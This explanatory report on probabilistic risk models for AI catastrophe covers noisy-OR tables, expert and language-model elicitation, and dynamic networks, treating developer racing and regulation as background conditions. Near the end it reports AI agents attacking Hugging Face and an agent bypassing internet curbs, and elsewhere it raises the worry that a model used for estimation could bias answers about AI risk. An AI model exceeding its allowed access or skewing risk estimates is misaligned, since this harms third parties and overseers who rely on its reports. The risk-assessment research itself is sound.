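Evidence about actual companies could come from their safety frameworks, which set out how they will test and restrict their models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of these documents. Of the changes it found, 75 per cent weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of the revisions did not fully identify 64 per cent of the material changes, and they left out weakenings more often than strengthenings. Anyone using these records therefore has to compare the full texts instead of relying on the companies' accounts.

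The 75 per cent is consistent with a race eroding safeguards, but also with other explanations. Companies may have dropped commitments that proved impractical, and nobody knows how the frameworks would have changed without competition. Zhu tests neither racing nor regulation as a cause. The figure describes written commitments, which are only indirect evidence of whether a test will miss a defect. The coding is also limited because a language model made the first pass and no second person coded the changes independently.

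The same records could still support a better test. For racing, researchers could check whether a company weakens its commitments more often in the months after a rival's major release than at other times. The order of events would help to separate the first arrangement of arrows from the second, in which poor testing comes before the race. For regulation, California's law on frontier AI requires only large developers to publish a safety framework, so researchers could compare how companies with and without that duty changed their frameworks before and after the law took effect. The comparison would be weak if few smaller developers publish a framework voluntarily, if all the companies changed course together, or if the large ones were already under different pressures.

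An experiment could measure the arrow into testing more directly. Researchers could plant known defects in systems and randomly assign test teams to either a normal schedule or the shortened one that developers adopt when a rival is about to launch. The miss rates under the two schedules would estimate the 0.6 and the 0.2, at least for the part of racing's effect that comes from lack of time. The experiment would not show whether competition also makes managers ignore what the testers find.

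## Can the numbers be supplied and kept current?

The experiment with planted defects would supply two of the six probabilities in the running example. A model with more conditions needs many more. Suppose four yes-or-no conditions affect both testing and review: racing, weak regulation, a shortage of funds and inexperienced staff. Each safeguard then has a table with 2⁴ = 16 rows, so the two tables need 32 probabilities. Many rows describe combinations that nobody has observed, such as a well-funded developer with inexperienced staff in a race under strong regulation.

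Long tables are also hard to fill in consistently. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* describes a variable with three parents, each with five states. The analyst must ask an expert the same question for each of the 125 combinations of parent states. Consecutive answers will mostly be consistent, but it is almost impossible to keep answers given far apart consistent.

### Ten numbers instead of 32

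The noisy-OR rule shortens the tables by combining each condition's own chance of causing a failure (its strength s) with the leak, which is the chance of failure from unlisted causes.

> P(failure) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

The product includes only the conditions that are present. With four conditions, each safeguard needs four strengths and a leak, so two safeguards need 10 numbers instead of 32. With ten conditions, they need 22 instead of 2,048.

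For testing, the leak is the ordinary miss rate of 0.2. Racing has a strength of 0.5, the same as the rushed miss in the fault tree. If inexperienced staff alone double the miss rate to 0.4, their strength is 0.25.

> Race and inexperienced staff: 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.70

If an analyst enters the full miss rates, 0.6 and 0.4, as the strengths, the formula counts the ordinary misses three times and gives 0.81. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) builds the correction into the formula, because experts naturally give the failure rate with one condition present.

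Leaving out the leak causes a different error. Murray and colleagues set it to zero in their cyberattack models for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they may not have listed every path to a successful attack. In the running example, where racing is the only listed condition, a leak of zero would mean that neither safeguard could fail without a race. The network would then wrongly make racing necessary for harm, as the inhibit gate does.

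### When conditions combine differently

According to Henrion, the noisy-OR rule requires that each condition be able to cause the failure by itself, and that its chance of doing so not depend on which other conditions are present. *A New Look at Causal Independence* (2013) treats the noisy-OR as one case of a wider property, causal independence, in which the order of the causes does not matter.

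The rule worked well in Henrion's own network, which had about 30 variables and helped diagnose root damage in apple trees. A plant pathologist had estimated the probability of late-season growth for all eight combinations of late pruning, late fertiliser and a warm autumn. For late pruning with a warm autumn, the pathologist directly estimated 0.9, and the rule gave 0.91. Another variable had 18 numbers in its full table, and five were enough to reproduce the table with errors of at most 0.15.

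Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (2013), in *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks*, used a version for variables with several levels, such as absent, mild, moderate and severe. Their medical network had 448 nodes but needed only a little over 560 probabilities. However, they started from an existing knowledge base that already rated the links between diseases and findings from 0 to 5, and converted those ratings into probabilities. Nobody has compiled a comparable record of how racing or weak regulation affects AI safeguards.

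The second requirement is the doubtful one for background conditions. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* reports that parents seldom act independently in the defence networks its method is meant for. In the earlier example of racing under weak regulation, the rule gave 0.23 for review instead of 0.80. That lowers the overall probability of harm from 0.016 to 0.0075, so the rule requires fewer numbers but cuts the estimated risk by more than half.

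The analyst can fix this without going back to the full table by adding racing under weak regulation as a separate cause with its own strength, 0.74. The rule then gives 0.80 again. The two safeguards with four conditions now need 11 numbers. An analyst should therefore ask experts which pairs of conditions make each other worse before using the rule.

No such shortcut applies to the probabilities of the conditions themselves. Four independent conditions require four numbers, but if any of them may depend on any other, it takes 15 numbers to specify the probabilities of all their combinations.

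### The case for simple models

In their report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which kind of model suits which kind of AI risk. The options they list include fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams. They warn that the choice is hard to revisit, so it deserves attention before anybody estimates a number.

Jackson and colleagues argue for simple models mainly because parameters might be correlated, and the number of pairs to consider rises from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent, which they say is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. But modelling these correlations requires more parameters, which can be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose.

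Participants doubted that present data justify much detail. A detailed model can look more accurate than a rough one even when its results depend heavily on a few poorly supported guesses. Murray and colleagues describe the same trade-off from their own work. Splitting an attack into small steps makes each one easier to estimate and shows where the attack is most likely to fail. But an expert who judges a whole stage can draw on knowledge of how such stages usually end, including routes that a list of steps would miss. Experts may also imagine different routes when they estimate the steps, so that the combined estimates do not describe any coherent attack.

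Murray and colleagues keep their models manageable partly by avoiding steps that are not necessary for the attack to succeed, which they call "nice to haves". This rule is sensible for the stages of an attack, but an analyst who applied it to background conditions would leave out most of them, because a contributing condition such as racing is by definition not necessary for success.

The argument for simplicity is therefore weaker for background conditions than for extra steps. If an analyst removes a step, an expert can often judge the larger stage directly. If the analyst removes a condition that several safeguards share, experts would have to supply the safeguards' joint probability of failure to get the right total, and few would think of safeguards in pairs. One shared parent node is a simple way to represent a dependence that would otherwise need a separate correlation for every pair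 of safeguards.

### Scenarios or a network?

Jackson and colleagues compare two current proposals, SaferAI's scenario method and the Berkeley group's network method.

| | Scenario method | Network method |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst models | One chain of events at a time, for a given attacker, target and method | The variables that together determine whether risk crosses a threshold |
| Typical result | A range for the year's damage | The probability that the risk is intolerable |
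| Natural place for a background condition | The fixed setting of the scenario | A node, such as the state of defences |
| Main difficulties | Small share of all scenarios covered, heavy demand for expert estimates | No loops, rapidly growing tables, few data for the tables |

The two methods are more alike than they appear in the table, because SaferAI also calculates its scenarios as Bayesian networks. They differ mainly in whether the analyst starts with a detailed attack (the scenario method) or the wider system (the network method). An analyst using the scenario method could later add racing as a parent of several steps. The network method so far has no set of estimates for the steps comparable to the scenario method's.

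The workshop favoured several models over a single one. Jackson and colleagues cite weather forecasting, where forecasters combine models and weight each by its past accuracy. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so the weights would also be a matter of judgement. A reader would learn more from the models' separate results than from an average with arbitrary weights. Agreement between the models is weak support for a result if the same few experts supplied the numbers for all of them.

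Coverage limits how any of these models can be used. Because a set of scenarios covers only part of the possible harm, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a regulator compare safeguards, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release.

### How accurate the numbers must be

Rough numbers are sometimes enough. Henrion shows that an error in the probability of a cause produces a smaller error in the probability of its effect, unless the effect follows the cause with certainty. The error shrinks further along a chain of causes. In the variant with national rivalry, the probability of a race is 0.8 with rivalry and 0.2 without it. If the analyst overestimates the probability of rivalry by 0.1, the estimate for a race is only 0.06 too high.

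A small absolute error can be large relative to the probability of a rare harm. In the running example, overestimating the probability of a race by 0.1 adds only 0.0028 to the probability of harm, but that is 17.5 per cent of the total. If a regulator's limit were close to the estimate, the error could change the decision.

Learning from evidence can require much more precise numbers. In Henrion's network, the weather gave a 0.95 probability that cold had damaged trees across a region, but nobody had reported any damage. The expert put the chance of no reports, if there was damage, at 0.025, which lowered the probability of damage to 0.33. An estimate of 0.1 would have lowered it only to 0.67. Similarly, an analyst who expects a race but sees none of its usual signs would need a good estimate of how often developers race without showing those signs.

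### Asking experts

SaferAI's study of ransomware attacks on small firms shows how much work it takes to get numbers from people. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to estimate the model's ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 estimates. For each one, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated everything again. A single model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

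Asking for every estimate with and without a race would raise the number of estimates from 50 to 100, and doing the same for weak regulation would raise it to 200. Asking instead for one adjustment to each of the ten quantities for each of the two conditions would add only 20 answers, but the analyst would then have to assume that a race has the same effect at every level of AI capability.

The experts' answers varied in quality. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, so Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between that distance and the width of the range for each expert. It ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, which suggests that some experts were overconfident or underconfident. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for attackers without AI, which they had apparently overlooked. Another gave the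 same answer for one quantity at every capability level.

Cybersecurity experts also have no special knowledge of how competition changes a developer's testing. Workshop participants suggested using people with a good record in general forecasting, but it is unclear whether these forecasters could judge technical questions such as the effect of AI on one stage of an attack. They may be better suited to background conditions, since forecasters often answer questions such as whether a government will pass a law.

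#### Language models as stand-ins

Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because nine attack models required thousands of estimates. Its low estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers compound because the quantities are multiplied. Halving the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack reduces the total to one eighth. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's.

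Some of the model's answers were also inconsistent. The prompt described an AI system that could complete every task up to a given difficulty, so raising that difficulty should never have lowered the estimated danger, but sometimes it did. The five simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, possibly because one model playing five roles varies less than five people do.

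The estimates did better in other tests. They changed sensibly when Murray and colleagues made the attackers more capable or the defences stronger, and they followed the same trend as one of two groups of human experts. But the two groups differed, so agreement with one does not show that the estimates are accurate. Jackson and colleagues cite other research in which language models gave informative starting estimates but were biased towards situations that are well represented in their training data, and in which different models gave different answers.

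Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the tool producing the estimates is the same kind of system as those being assessed. A capable model might recognise that it is helping to assess AI risk and give biased answers as a result. The problem would be worse for estimates about racing between developers, because an analyst who asks a commercial model how far competition weakens testing is relying on a product of one of the competitors. Using models from several developers would help with biases specific to one company, but not with those that all the models share.

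### Conditions that respond to events

Even accurate numbers may become outdated. A race makes incidents more likely, and an incident may lead a government to tighten regulation, which may slow the race. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain such a loop.

For example, suppose there is a race exactly when regulation is weak, and regulation is weak exactly when there is no race. Each table makes sense alone, but every combination of the two variables contradicts one of the tables. Multiplying the table entries gives each combination a probability of zero, but the four probabilities should add up to 1. There is no contradiction over time, because the government tightens regulation after the race starts, and the race then ends.

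#### A copy of each variable for each period

The usual remedy is a dynamic Bayesian network, which has a separate copy of each variable for every period and arrows that run only forward in time. For example, a network could cover two years with ten releases each, using the table in which harm per release depends on racing and weak regulation. Both conditions start with a probability of 0.5, and a race in the first year continues into the second. An incident occurs if at least one release in the first year causes harm. If an incident occurs while regulation is weak, there is a 0.8 probability that the government strengthens it. Otherwise regulation stays the same.

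| First year | Probability | Harm per release in the second year, if regulation cannot change | Harm per release in the second year, if incidents tighten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0.86 | 0.0127 | 0.0127 |
| Incident | 0.14 | 0.0371 | 0.0164 |
| Average | | 0.0160 | 0.0132 |

An incident has two effects here. It is evidence of a race under weak regulation, which raises the estimate from 0.016 to 0.0371. It also changes the regulation, which brings the estimate back down to 0.0164. A static network includes only the first effect, so its user would be too pessimistic after an incident if governments do respond.

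The new network needs one more table, for regulation in the second year, with four rows. If the same table applies from each year to the next, the analyst can extend the network to ten years without further estimates. But the 0.8 is the hardest number in the example to support, because governments have had few serious AI incidents to respond to. The periods must also be no longer than the time governments take to respond. If a government reacts within weeks, a network with yearly periods will miss part of the effect.

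#### House events that change by phase

An analyst using a fault tree can set the house events differently for each phase. Suppose there is a race in both years, and regulation is weak in the first and strong in the second. The probability of harm per release is then 0.048 in the first year and 0.012 in the second. With ten releases a year, the chance of at least one harmful release over the two years is 46 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if regulation stays weak.

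The analyst chooses the sequence of conditions in advance, so the tree needs no estimate of how governments react, but it also cannot make the tightening of rules depend on whether an incident occurs. Two conditions have 16 possible sequences over two years and 1,024 over five. The analyst must also check whether failures carry over from one phase to the next. A defective system released in the first year may still be in use in the second, however strict the new rules for releases are.

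#### Simulating the developers

In an agent-based simulation, each developer and regulator follows a behavioural rule and reacts to the others step by step. For example, a developer might shorten its tests whenever a rival is about to launch, and a regulator might demand longer tests after an incident. The analyst runs the simulation many times and counts how often harm follows. The simulation can handle feedback loops because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

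A simulation's rules need evidence as much as probability tables do. The race experiment suggests that developers may follow a rival's unsafe choices, but it hardly shows how strongly a company would do so. It can also be hard to trace why a simulation produced a given result. A practical compromise would be to use the simulation to estimate a few rows of a network's tables, such as how often a race continues after new regulation, and then publish the network.

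Jackson and colleagues think it is technically feasible to build such changes into a model, but warn that this adds many parameters and much uncertainty. The alternative is a static model that analysts update often. Participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up with new risks.

### Racing and regulation in 2026

Events in 2026 show how often such updates might be needed. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This safeguard therefore depends explicitly on the state of the race, which supports an arrow from racing to safeguards, at least in one company's stated policy.

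OpenAI has paused training after incidents. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026), it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced this pause to an incident on 20 September, whereas the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents over the summer. An analyst estimating how quickly a developer reacts would need to know which account is right.

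President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If "weak regulation" means that regulators have no legal power to hold back a release, the accord does not change that variable, and the analyst would at most revise the tables for testing and review.

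These changes took less than eight months and did not all go in the same direction. Murray and colleagues use a static network with a one-year horizon, which they consider pragmatic because data are scarce. Such a model built in January would have treated racing and the developers' responses to it as constant throughout.

Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and updating a model when that evidence changes, not only on a fixed schedule. Their example triggers include a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack and the failure of a core assumption. A new law or a company's withdrawal of a commitment would count as the failure of a core assumption only if the analyst had written down the assumption about regulation or racing.

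### Tests that could settle the dispute

Researchers usually choose between a simple model and a detailed one by comparing their predictions with what happened. Catastrophic AI accidents have not occurred, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest validating parts of a model. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. They add that security companies could check one of their models, which implies a substantial rise in ransomware attacks that both lock and steal data once AI systems can complete all the tasks in a particular benchmark.

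A backtest for background conditions could use the records of developers' behaviour. Two teams would build models using only evidence from before 2026, one with a node for racing and one without. Each team would predict how likely every major developer was to weaken a safety commitment or delay a release in each month of 2026. If the node for racing did not improve the predictions, the case for including it would be weaker. The teams should not include people who followed that year's news closely or language models trained on it.

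Researchers could plant defects to test whether safeguards fail together. In the running example, testing and review both fail for 16 per cent of defective systems, compared with 12 per cent if they were independent. Detecting this difference with a probability of 0.8, at the 5 per cent significance level, would take about 250 planted defects. If the researchers also assigned a normal or rushed schedule to each test, about 25 defects on each schedule would be enough to detect the rise in testing's miss rate from 0.2 on a normal schedule to 0.6 on a rushed one. Including a background condition explicitly can therefore reduce the data needed, although it adds a variable to the model.

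Two teams could also model the same scenario with different devices, for example one with house events in a fault tree and the other with a Bayesian network. Jackson and colleagues note that results from different kinds of model are hard to compare, so the teams would first have to agree on the outputs, namely the probability of harm for each combination of racing and regulation, and the effect of one policy. Both teams should receive the same evidence and expert answers. Halfway through, the organisers could announce that a government had repealed a law, then record how many numbers each team had to re-estimate and how long the revision took.
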